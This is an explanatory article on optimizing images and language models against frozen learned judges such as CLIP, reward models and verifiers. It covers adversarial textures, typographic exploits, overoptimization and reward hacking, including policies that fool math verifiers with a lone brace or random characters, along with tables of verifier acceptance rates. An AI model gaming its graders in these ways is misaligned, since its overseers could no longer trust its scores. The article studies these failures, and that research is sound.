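# Optimizing images against frozen vision-language scorers, and what it reveals about optimizing against learned judges

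## Learned judges and the ways of optimizing against them

A learned judge is a machine-learning model that people use to measure quality. Nobody can write a formula for a good picture of a waterfall or a helpful answer to a medical question, so developers train a model to score attempts and then search for attempts that score well. The search may adjust a single picture, or it may change the weights of a generator, which is then called a policy. The judge is usually frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed during the search.

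The first widely seen examples of optimizing against a learned judge came from image-making. In early 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model that rates how well a picture matches a piece of text, and hobbyists and researchers soon began steering image generators toward images that CLIP scored highly. Many of the results were striking, but others were textures that looked like noise, or pictures with the requested word painted into them. Sometimes the score kept rising while viewers saw no improvement. Developers now train language models against learned judges too, using some of the same methods, so it matters which of these failures are specific to images and which arise from optimizing against learned judges in general.

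### CLIP and its score

CLIP is a vision-language scorer made of two neural networks. An image encoder f turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a text encoder g turns a caption into a list of the same length. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

s = cos(f(image), g(text))

It reaches 1 when the embeddings point the same way and falls to 0 when they are perpendicular.

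Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders from scratch on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. At each step they took a batch of N = 32,768 pairs, computed all N × N similarities, and adjusted the encoders to raise the similarities of the N true pairings and lower those of the N² − N false ones. The loss averages two cross-entropy errors, one for identifying each image's caption among the N in the batch and one for identifying each caption's image. The team had first trained a network to predict the words of each caption, but it learned to recognize object classes three times more slowly than a crude baseline that ignored word order. Replacing prediction with matching made that baseline another four times as efficient.

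This training task limits what the score can mean. The encoders learned to match each web image to its own caption among the others in the batch. The loss does not depend on whether an image is well made, and the training data included no set of images constructed to raise the score. A high score is therefore good evidence of a match for images like those in the training data, and much weaker evidence for anything else.

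### Reward models and model-graded evaluators

A reward model is a judge that learns from human preferences. People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either one a mark, and the Bradley-Terry model, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes as simple and widely used, converts such choices into scores. It sets the chance that output A beats output B to the logistic function of the difference in their scores:

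P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give even odds, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* to build InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Their contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and every pair within a ranking became one comparison. The reward model was a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. It was trained to minimize −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where x is the prompt, y₊ the preferred response and y₋ the rejected one. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it, and the team had to set the zero point themselves. The labels were noisy, with contractors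 agreeing with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the labelers whose rankings they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6%.

Image generation has its own reward models. PickScore and Human Preference Score v2 learned from people's choices between two generated images for the same prompt. The LAION aesthetics predictor, a frequent target in the experiments, is a linear model fitted to 176,000 human ratings. Its input is a CLIP embedding, so it cannot respond to any feature of an image that the embedding leaves out.

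A model-graded evaluator is a general language model prompted to grade outputs, and it needs no preference training of its own. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, distinguish three formats: choosing between two answers, grading a single answer, and grading with a reference solution. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But in a small test on math questions, GPT-4 passed a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, in 6 when told to reason step by step, and in 3 when given a reference solution.

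To train on such verdicts, a developer has to turn them into numbers. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared several ways of doing it, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader throughout. The simplest takes a rating from 1 to 10 and rescales it. Another gives the grader a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria written for that prompt, collects a yes or no on each, and computes

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

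where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria weigh 1.0 and important ones 0.7, so a response that meets two essential criteria and misses one important one earns 2.0/2.7, or about 0.74. A third variant shows the grader the whole rubric and asks for one overall rating. The format made a large difference to the trained model. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, a policy trained on bare ratings scored 23.9%, one trained on ratings against a reference answer 31.7%, and one trained on overall ratings with a rubric 35.9%.

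Graders also make mistakes in the policy's favor. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared several graders with the majority vote of three frontier models, using answers from a policy that had not yet trained against any of those graders. GPT-4o-mini credited a criterion that the panel rejected in 10.3% of its medical verdicts and 19.8% of its science verdicts. The larger GPT-OSS-120B did so in 4.8% and 5.5%. These are shares of all verdicts, including those on good answers, so the false-positive rate, meaning how often a judge accepts a given kind of bad output, must be higher.

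### Ways of applying pressure

Methods of optimizing against a judge differ in how much of the judge they need. Some need its weights, others only its scores.

Anyone who has a scorer's weights can compute how a small change to each pixel would affect the score, then change all the pixels at once in the direction that raises it. This is gradient ascent on pixels. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) write the objective as score(I) = cos(f(I), u), where f(I) is the image's embedding and u is the target text's. The standard CLIP input has 150,528 pixel values and the embedding has only 512, so a vast number of images share nearly the same embedding. Plain gradient ascent tends to produce an image that looks like noise, even though its embedding matches u almost perfectly.

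The next method puts a generator between the optimizer and the pixels. In 2021 the favorite was VQGAN, a network that decodes a compact code, the latent vector z, into an image. Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, describe the loop:

1. Encode a starting image as z. Random pixels serve for a new picture, and a photograph serves for an edit.
2. Decode z into a candidate image and make many randomly cropped and altered copies, which steadies the gradient.
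3. Embed the copies and the prompt with CLIP. The loss is the squared spherical distance between the embeddings, which shrinks as their cosine similarity grows, averaged over the copies.
4. Backpropagate the loss, which means applying the chain rule backward, through CLIP and then through the decoder as far as z.
5. Update z with the Adam optimizer at a learning rate of 0.15, then return to step 2, for 400 rounds in all.

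Neither network's weights change. Unconstrained optimization left patches of unwanted texture, so the loss also includes a small penalty on the mean square of the entries of z. Raters scored how well each image matched its prompt on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave VQGAN-CLIP a mean of 4.6, against 3.3 for the best of three rival systems, even though the rivals could show their best image out of five. The test covered only twelve prompts, which the VQGAN-CLIP team had picked, but it shows that optimizing for a CLIP score can produce what people asked for.

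Diffusion models allow a gentler kind of steering. Such a model starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. At step t it looks at the noisy image xₜ, predicts a mean μ and a variance Σ for the slightly cleaner image that should come next, and draws from that distribution. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, shift the mean toward the caption c by adding the gradient of CLIP's score, scaled by a factor λ:

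μ̂(xₜ | c) = μ(xₜ | c) + λ · Σ(xₜ | c) · ∇ₓ [f(xₜ) · g(c)]

The dot product f · g stands in for the cosine, and λ is the guidance scale. This technique copies an older one that uses an image classifier instead of CLIP, in which a larger scale made samples better but less varied. The generator still influences every step because its own mean remains in the formula. However, the judge has to score half-finished, noisy images that are unlike anything in CLIP's training set, so Nichol and colleagues trained a special CLIP on noised images. They also compared the approach with classifier-free guidance, which doesn't use a separate judge.

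These methods optimize one image at a time. A developer can make the gain permanent by backpropagating through the image and the sampling steps to update the generator's weights. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) introduced one such method, DRaFT, in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, and Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) introduced a similar one, AlignProp, in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*. Memory is the main obstacle, since the chain rule needs the intermediate results of every step. Prabhudesai and colleagues report that a naive implementation needs about a terabyte of GPU memory. They halved that by training small add-on matrices in place of the full weights, then cut it to 15 gigabytes by recomputing intermediate results on demand. DRaFT's lighter variants send the gradient through only the last K steps.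 *Reward Score Matching* (2026) explains that the full chain gives an unbiased gradient but needs a prohibitive amount of memory, while truncation saves memory but makes the gradient less accurate. Clark and colleagues found that truncation also made training faster and better, because gradients through the full chain could explode.

What if the judge has no usable gradient? The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes one workaround, LaSRO, which trains a differentiable stand-in for the judge and backpropagates through that. Reinforcement learning is the more common answer, and it needs only scores. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat each denoising step as a decision. The state consists of the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, the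 action is the next image, and the reward r arrives only when the picture is finished. Their algorithm, DDPO, in its simplest form estimates the direction of improvement as the average over sampled runs of

Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) · r(x₀, c)

where p is the policy's probability for each step and x₀ the finished picture. Steps on the way to high-scoring pictures become more likely, and the judge can be anything that returns a number. Black and colleagues used the size of the compressed image file, and also a model-graded pipeline in which the vision-language model LLaVA describes the picture and a second program measures how closely the description matches the prompt. The price is speed. Clark and colleagues raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster by using the gradient that DDPO throws away.

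Language models normally train this way too, though for a different reason. A reward model is differentiable, but text consists of discrete tokens, and no word is a tiny step away from "waterfall", so the gradient of the score ordinarily stops where the policy samples its tokens. Ouyang and colleagues optimized InstructGPT with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO, which compares responses to the same prompt, and drew 16 responses for each prompt.

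Best-of-n, the least demanding method, draws n outputs, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. It leaves the generator's weights unchanged, and it would work even with a judge that could only pick the best output without giving scores. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's generator DALL-E, ranked 512 samples per caption with a CLIP-like contrastive image-text model, though standard measures of image quality showed diminishing returns beyond 32. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) used a newer scorer, VQAScore, to rank images from outside generators accessed through their public interfaces. Choosing from as few as three candidates improved how well the images matched their prompts.

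### Proxy, gold and the distance between policies

These methods all raise a proxy score, the number the judge returns. The proxy stands in for the gold score, a better measure of quality and the one people want to improve. Human ratings are the usual gold score, but they are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a large reward model, which labeled comparisons for training smaller ones. They could then optimize against a small model and measure the gold score with the large one at any point. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while the gold score falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Reward hacking is a related term for earning a high proxy score without serving the intended goal.

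The usual yardstick for how far a policy has moved is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from its starting point. For a policy π and a starting policy π₀,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over outputs y drawn from π, of log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

It is zero when the two agree and grows as π concentrates on outputs that π₀ rarely produced. Developers often build it into the objective, so that the policy maximizes

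expected score − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

and β sets the price of moving away. Ouyang and colleagues charged this price token by token, with the stated aim of limiting overoptimization. The ideal solution has a simple form, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give as

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

With β = 1, if one output scores 2 points above another, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by e², or about 7.4. An output that π₀ never produces stays at probability zero whatever its score, but a high-scoring output that π₀ rarely produces can end up with most of the probability if β is small enough.

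Best-of-n has no β, but n similarly controls how far the policy moves from the original. Beirami and colleagues proved that the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, a formula long treated in the literature as exact. For example, if a policy flips a fair coin and the judge prefers heads, a large n makes heads nearly certain. The divergence then levels off at log 2, about 0.69, while the bound grows without limit. The formula is close when the policy is unlikely to produce the same output twice in n draws, as with long texts. Even a large n moves a policy only modestly by this measure, since the bound is about 5.2 for n = 512 and 10 for n = 60,000.

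KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimization methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization. Ascent on raw pixels has no starting policy from which to measure the divergence.

The image and language cases differ in two notable ways. The judge's gradient can be applied directly to an image, but ordinarily not to a text. Also, training a language model always begins from a starting policy, which an optimizer working on bare pixels doesn't have.

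| Case | What changes | What the judge receives | Does the judge's gradient reach the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images: ascent on pixels | The pixels of one image | That image | Yes |
| Images: VQGAN-CLIP | The latent vector behind one image | Altered crops of the decoded image | Yes, and continues to the latent vector |
| Images: CLIP guidance | The mean of each denoising step | A partly denoised image | Yes, at every step |
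| Images: DRaFT, AlignProp | The generator's weights | The finished image | Yes, and continues into the weights |
| Images: DDPO | The generator's weights | The finished image | No |
| Language: reinforcement learning on a reward model | The policy's weights | Prompt and response | No |
| Language: reinforcement learning on a model-graded evaluator | The policy's weights | Prompt and response, often with a reference or rubric | No |
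| Either: best-of-n | Only the choice among n outputs | Each finished output | No |

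## Noise-like patterns that earn high scores

Using plain gradient ascent on pixels to make a picture of a volcano usually produces an adversarial texture, a noise-like pattern that a judge scores highly but a person cannot read. This happens because CLIP gives high scores to a great many unreadable images, and plain ascent moves toward one of those instead of a recognizable volcano.

### Why pixel ascent ends in noise

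CLIP compresses the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 color image into 512 numbers. To a first approximation, any image can therefore change in at least 150,528 − 512 = 150,016 independent directions without changing its embedding. Fort and Whitaker point out that the images matching a given caption include both natural pictures and noise. But natural pictures are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel grids, because neighboring pixels in a photograph mostly have similar colors, which is almost never true of a grid of random values.

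Compression explains only part of the failure. CLIP's embedding also responds strongly to fine patterns that people barely notice. A judge that shrank every picture to a 13 × 13 thumbnail before scoring it would reduce 150,528 numbers to 507 and map countless images to the same output, but any two images with the same thumbnail would look alike from across a room.

Gradient ascent exploits those patterns efficiently. Let gᵢ be the slope of the score with respect to pixel value i. If ascent changes each value by ηgᵢ, for some small step size η, the score rises by about

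η Σ gᵢ²

No term in this sum is negative, so changes too small to see can matter when 150,528 of them add up. The sum is the same whether neighboring pixels move together or in opposite directions. Where the slopes vary from one pixel to the next, the accumulated steps look like speckle.

### Direct ascent synthesis

Fort and Whitaker found a way to get readable pictures from CLIP without a generator. Their method, direct ascent synthesis, still climbs the gradient of CLIP's score, but it writes the image as a sum of layers at different resolutions:

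I = ½ + ½ tanh(Σᵣ resize₂₂₄(Pᵣ)), with r running from 1 to 224

Each Pᵣ is an r × r color image, which the resize function enlarges to 224 × 224. P₁ is a single color covering the whole picture, and P₂₂₄ has a separate value for every pixel. The tanh function squeezes the sum of the layers so that pixel values stay between 0 and 1. The optimizer adjusts all the layers at once.

At each step the method makes 32 copies of the image, shifts each one at random by up to 56 pixels horizontally and vertically, and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The working image is 336 × 336 pixels, which leaves a margin for the shifts, and the final picture is the central 224 × 224. OpenAI's CLIP model and two open versions trained on different datasets score the copies. The optimizer averages their gradients at each of 100 gradient descent steps, with a learning rate of 0.2. The process takes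 seconds on one GPU.

Fort and Whitaker use three pictures to show what the ingredients do. Optimizing the pixels directly gives the familiar noise. Adding the random alterations and the three CLIP models, but not the layers, gives an image with some structure that is still incoherent. Adding the layers as well gives a natural-looking, readable picture. This is thin evidence, because there are no scores or human ratings, and none of the pictures shows the effect of the layers alone. Fort and Whitaker do report that neither the layers nor the random alterations are enough by themselves, and that the second and third CLIP models help only slightly.

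Comparing the second and third pictures is still informative, because the judges and the alterations stay the same and only the parametrization of the image changes. The layers don't rule out any image, since P₂₂₄ alone could produce every possible picture. Optimizing against the same frozen judges can therefore produce either noise or a recognizable picture, depending on the parametrization.

Algebra partly explains why the method avoids noise. Suppose one value in a coarse layer covers a block of 100 pixels. Its slope is roughly the sum of the 100 pixel slopes. If these all equal a, the coarse value moves the whole block by 100ηa, while the finest layer moves each pixel by only ηa. If half the slopes are a and half are −a, as in speckle, they cancel and the coarse value does not move. Broad shapes therefore grow much faster than speckle and can raise the score before much speckle builds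 up. As in photographs, the power of patterns in the finished images falls roughly as the inverse square of spatial frequency. But Fort and Whitaker say they lack a full theory of why the method avoids noise so well. Its results also varied in quality between runs and prompts, and some CLIP models produced poor images for no obvious reason.

Recognizable pictures can still exploit the scorer. Fort and Whitaker also had to give a negative weight to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", because otherwise the search tended to write out the prompt's content as text in the image.

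The layers have since worked on newer models that combine vision and language. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, applied them to Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, and ran a smaller test on InternVL 3 8B. Their target was a concept inside the model, not a caption score. To represent "Jupiter" at a given layer of the network, they took the model's internal activation on that word and subtracted the average activation over 100 unrelated words. They then optimized an image for 600 steps to make its activation at that layer point in the same direction.

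A close match inside Gemma could be an exploit, so Wybitul and colleagues showed each image to a different model, GPT-5, and asked what it depicted. They tried more than 100 concepts in 13 categories. At the first of Gemma's 34 layers, GPT-5 recognized more than half of the animals, 70% of the seasons and half of the activities. It had a hint about the category, so guessing among the four seasons would be right a quarter of the time. Without hints, it reliably recognized only the animals. Recognition collapsed in the middle layers. These figures are lower bounds on how far Gemma's representations of words and images agree, because a readable image may exist even where the search failed to find one.

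### Predictive patterns that people do not use

It is tempting to call a high-scoring texture a plain mistake by the judge. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many such patterns carry real information. They studied adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberately chosen changes that make a classifier give the wrong label. For a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, they call a function f of the image x a useful feature if it agrees with the label on average:

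E[y · f(x)] > 0

The feature is robust if this remains true after the worst small change δ that an adversary could make to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature helps to classify ordinary images, but a small change to the image can reverse what the feature indicates. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will learn such features along with recognizable ones such as ears and tails.

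Ilyas and colleagues tested this with a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They took images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and chose a random target class for each. They altered each image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to the target class, then gave it that label. A picture labeled "cat" might still look like a dog. A new classifier trained only on these images was right on 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labeled test images, compared with 10% for chance and 95.3% for normal training. On a subset of the larger ImageNet collection, the same method reached 87.9%. The visible contents of the training images could hardly have taught the classifier this, so the invisible changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats.

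In a harsher version, every image in a given class received the same wrong label, so the features people could see pointed consistently to the wrong answer. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 43.7%. It is less clear why people miss these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of the result, suggests that human eyesight may not be sharp enough, or that people may be unable to grasp fine patterns spread across a whole image.

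Some adversarial examples do not fit this account. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the relabeling experiment and got a similar 62.0%, but also isolated a kind of adversarial image that exploits the quirks of a single network. They trained several copies of a classifier from different random starting weights and built images that fooled one copy but not the others. A new classifier trained on these images scored 11.3%, close to chance, so the changes had taught it almost nothing about real images. Random flips, crops, small rotations and color shifts restored the attacked network's original label for about 86% of these images, compared with under 5% of ordinary adversarial ones.

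The kind of pattern an attack finds depends on how much it may change the image. When Crawford and colleagues limited the change in each pixel value to 3/255, about 40% of the successful attacks had almost no effect on the other copies. At 8/255, the share was 0.2%. Pixel ascent on CLIP has no such limit, which suggests that its textures consist mostly of patterns that CLIP learned from its data. That would fit the second of Fort and Whitaker's pictures, where random alterations and extra models could have removed one model's quirks and left the shared patterns. Both points are inferences, because Crawford and colleagues tested small image classifiers, not CLIP.

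If many textures consist of predictive patterns, removing them from the image doesn't stop the judge from responding to them. Ilyas and colleagues warn that forcing a model's explanations to look natural hides features the model uses. A readable volcano from direct ascent synthesis shows that CLIP's embedding holds a lot of information about how volcanoes look, but we can learn little from it about what else raises the score.

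### The counterpart in text

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) contains one of the first records of what a language model writes when it is optimized too much. The team trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then used reinforcement learning to train several policies against it, each with a different penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with further optimization people liked them less and less, until a higher score from the reward model predicted a worse summary.

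Stiennon and colleagues published samples from a policy whose KL divergence from its starting point had reached 250. The summary of a post about a landlord who had not repaired a broken fridge began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Other summaries reused the same stock phrases and misspellings for posts about gymnastics, scars and a roommate who was secretly charging a guest rent. They describe the summaries as long, poor and full of idiosyncrasies, but note that they still gave the rough gist of each post.

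A divergence of 250 is very large. If the summaries ran to the task's limit of 48 tokens, it averages about 5.2 per token, so the tokens the policy chose were typically about 180 times as likely under it as under the starting model. The output was strange, but it still consisted of recognizable words about the right subject, whereas pixel ascent would have produced noise.

Real noise does appear when the judge is a verifier, a model that checks a final answer against a reference solution. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized language model, on math problems. Hand-written rules checked each answer first, and a verifier rechecked the ones they rejected, because the rules rejected about 14% of correct answers. The reward had no KL penalty.

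An off-the-shelf verifier with 1.5 billion parameters worked well in this role. The policy's average over six math benchmarks peaked at 57.3, against 55.0 with the rules alone. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the same verifier on about 20,000 examples of correct judgments, which made it more accurate on a fixed test set. Training against the fine-tuned verifier went normally for about 450 iterations. Then the reward jumped, while the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct fell steeply and the policy's benchmark results collapsed. The policy had begun, on its own, to answer problems with a single punctuation mark, such as an opening brace, or with long runs of random characters. Training reward also diverged from GPT-4o's judgments on a second math dataset and on a general science dataset. In the science run, the policy finished at 35.9% on a test of graduate-level questions, slightly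 below its 36.4% before training.

The verifier's written reasoning suggests how the single symbol succeeded. In one published case, the correct answer was 0.3 and the policy submitted only an opening brace. The verifier treated the submission as a set containing 0.3, and treated a set with one number as equivalent to that number. The 0.3 could only have come from the reference solution in the verifier's prompt. If this case is typical, the resemblance to adversarial textures is partly superficial. A texture probably scores well because it contains patterns associated with the requested object, whereas the brace contained no part of the correct answer until the verifier added it from the reference solution.

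Huang and colleagues tested how common such weaknesses are by giving a range of verifiers 13 kinds of worthless answer to 471 problems. Two kinds were noise-like, consisting of symbols or random characters. Others included bare assertions of correctness and planted instructions. The table shows how often some of the verifiers accepted the noise-like answers.

| Verifier | Lone symbols | Random characters | Result as a judge in math training |
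|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, off the shelf | 23.6% | 20.8% | No exploitation seen |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 29.5% | 10.6% | Exploited with both |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 18.9% | 5.1% | Not tried |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 0.0% | Not tried |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.2% | 0.0% | No exploitation seen |

Larger models were fooled less often, but one with 72 billion parameters and extra mathematical training still accepted nearly a fifth of answers consisting of a single symbol. The most robust verifier, xVerify, is a small model that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy against its larger version, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the one based on GPT-4o's verdicts. They suggest that written reasoning gives a bad answer more opportunity to mislead the verifier, and that training on a plain choice between correct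 and incorrect teaches a model to ignore irrelevant features. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations or rule out other differences between the models.

In the first two rows of the table, the off-the-shelf verifier accepted random characters twice as often as the fine-tuned one, yet no policy exploited this weakness. Huang and colleagues guess that their policy was not capable enough to find it. Later work suggests the explanation is exposure, which combines how often a judge accepts a kind of bad output with how often the starting policy produces it.

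### Why noise is rarer in text

Pixel ascent routinely produces noise, while language models seldom do, even when noise would score well with their judge. The difference probably comes from how the two methods search, but this is an inference, since none of these experiments compared them on the same judge.

Pixel ascent can build a texture from thousands of tiny changes that each raise the score a little. Text cannot be changed this gradually, because its smallest possible change is a whole token. An answer halfway between sense and gibberish may score nothing, so the score need not rise with each change.

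Reinforcement learning also strengthens only what the policy has already sampled, and a policy that learned from human writing rarely samples noise. If each character independently had a 1% chance of being out of place, ten in a row would turn up once in 10²⁰ tries. An output of a single symbol needs only one unlikely choice followed by a stop, so short exploits should be much easier to find by chance than long ones.

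Counts of how often an ordinary policy produces worthless answers support the second reason. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) sampled 174,760 answers to math problems from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They searched for 14 kinds of worthless answer, including the 13 that Huang and colleagues had used, and found 19 such answers, or about one in 9,200. When they trained this model against the fine-tuned verifier that had failed in the earlier study, it produced only five such answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the verifier.

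A person reading samples would rarely see an answer that occurs once in 9,200, but a large training run generates enough answers to include many of them. Huang and colleagues generated 8,192 answers per iteration, or about 3.7 million by the time exploitation began to rise sharply. At the rate Lyu and colleagues measured, about 400 of those would be worthless. The two groups used different models, so the true number could be very different. The long strings of random characters are harder to explain. Perhaps the policy had already become less fluent, since the reward didn't penalize it for drifting away from ordinary text.

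The rarity of noise in text is therefore weak evidence that the judges are sound. Lyu and colleagues also tested two models released in 2026. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of their 14 sample strings on at most 1.5% of problems, but Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone opening brace on 84.7%.

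## Typographic exploits in images and empty claims in text

Some exploits are easy for a person to recognize, unlike adversarial textures, which look meaningless. An image generator asked for a pizza can paint the word "pizza". This is a typographic exploit, in which the judge responds to the written word rather than the object it names. The closest equivalent in text is when a language model asked to solve a problem writes only the heading "Solution", which looks like part of a correct answer but doesn't solve the problem.

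### Why a written word counts as evidence

CLIP's training rewards any clue that connects an image with its caption, and visible writing is often an excellent clue. Shop signs, book covers and packaging tend to show words that also appear in their captions. If one caption in 1,000 mentions pizza, an encoder that can read "pizza" on a menu narrows the candidate captions in a training batch from 32,768 to about 33. Recognizing an actual pizza narrows them just as much, so the loss gives the encoder little reason to distinguish the written word from the food.

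Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that the model was learning to read, and suggested attacking it with written words. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found individual units in the image encoder that respond to a subject in photographs, drawings and writing alike. One responds to spiders, Spider-Man and the written word "spider", and another to the color yellow and the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". The team suggests that the text encoder naturally groups words by topic, so the image encoder has to build visual versions of the same topics to match it.

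To test what this does to CLIP's judgments, Goh and colleagues stuck handwritten labels on household objects. CLIP classified an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod. They then automated the attack by pasting a short text in the same eight places on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet. Without the added text, a simple classifier fitted to CLIP's image features correctly identified the main object in 74.2% of the photographs. An attack succeeded if the classifier's first choice changed to the target.

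| Target | Pasted text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | 7.0% | 36.4% |

These words are not typical, because the team chose them by looking for units that respond to particular texts and by searching the class names for ones that worked. But "meow" and "$$$" don't name their targets, so the image encoder must be doing more than matching a word to an identical label. OpenAI's companion article, *Multimodal neurons*, traces the "$$$" attack to a single "finance" unit that responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs.

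In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah disputed that CLIP mistakes the apple for an iPod. In the test, CLIP completes a caption with one class name, and no option mentions an apple with a label on it. CLIP might detect both the apple and the label, but the test couldn't show this. The writer Gwern Branwen replied with a demonstration in which better-worded captions made the attack much less effective, which supports Shah's reading.

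That is a good defense of CLIP as a classifier, but it matters less when someone optimizes an image against CLIP's score. If the target caption is "pizza", adding lettering helps whenever it raises the score for "pizza", even if the image would match "a sign that says pizza" better still.

### Labels against pixels

Small changes to many pixels can override a written label. In *Pixels still beat text* (2021), Fort handwrote the ten CIFAR-10 class names and pasted these labels onto the test images. Correct labels raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37% to 100% on 10,000 images. A wrong label typically changed CLIP's answer to the word on the label. Fort then used gradient ascent to make hard-to-see pixel changes that pushed labeled images toward a different class, and CLIP's answer changed again. Even a correct label gave no noticeable protection. When Fort alternated new labels with new pixel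 changes, CLIP's answer matched whichever came last.

In one example, a "deer" label made the model classify a bird as a deer, and pixel changes across the whole image then made it classify the image as an automobile with 98% confidence. Changing only the pixels outside the label still gave 96%, so the changes did not work mainly by making the label illegible. Changes with the same budget often failed when Fort confined them to the label, though this may only be because the label covers a small area. These results are individual examples, without success rates for the attacks.

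If pixel changes are this powerful, an optimizer that can adjust every pixel freely can usually raise the score without producing text. Lettering should become more common when something suppresses the textures. This fits the results of direct ascent synthesis, which produces recognizable pictures instead of noise but still tended to spell out the prompt. Words remain legible after a shift or a little noise, and training on captioned web images encourages CLIP models to learn to read. Measures that remove textures may therefore leave typographic exploits intact.

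Fort and Whitaker countered the lettering with a negative prompt, a phrase that the image should *not* match. With u as the embedding of the requested caption and v as the embedding of "Optical Character Recognition", both scaled to length 1, the score becomes

cos(f(I), u) − w · cos(f(I), v)

They set w to 0.3 for a varied set of pictures and to 0.6 for volcanoes and winter scenes of Cambridge. Suppose that adding a word raises the match with the caption by 0.05 and the match with the negative prompt by 0.10. The word then raises the total score by 0.02 at w = 0.3 but lowers it by 0.01 at w = 0.6. The frozen judge is unchanged, so adding text still raises the score whenever the gain in caption match exceeds the weighted penalty. A negative prompt of this kind would also discourage lettering that belongs in the picture, such as the word on a stop sign.

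Negative prompts are unreliable. *CLIPDraw* (2021), an earlier method that optimizes drawings against CLIP, compares two drawings made from the same random start, one of them with a penalty on "Words and text" at 0.3 times the weight of the main prompt. The penalized drawing had fewer words, but it also had a set of faces that the other lacked. Many other negative prompts had a negligible effect, and a general one such as "a low-quality drawing" did not consistently improve quality.

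Another option is to make the judge worse at reading. *Dyslexify* describes how to switch off the attention heads (small components of the image encoder) that carry information about written words. This improved CLIP's performance by up to 22.06% on images with misleading text and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1%. But fixed attack images are easier to resist than an optimizer that keeps searching for whatever the altered encoder still responds to.

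### The eight turtles

An image generator can learn to put writing in its images without access to the judge's gradient. Black and colleagues saw this when they used DDPO to train Stable Diffusion v1.4 on a reward that used BERTScore to compare LLaVA's descriptions of the images with the prompts.

The team tried prompts of the form "n animals", which ask for a specific number of some animal. The generator learned to write text resembling the requested number instead of drawing that many animals. One published picture shows eight turtles beneath the words "sixx ttutttas".

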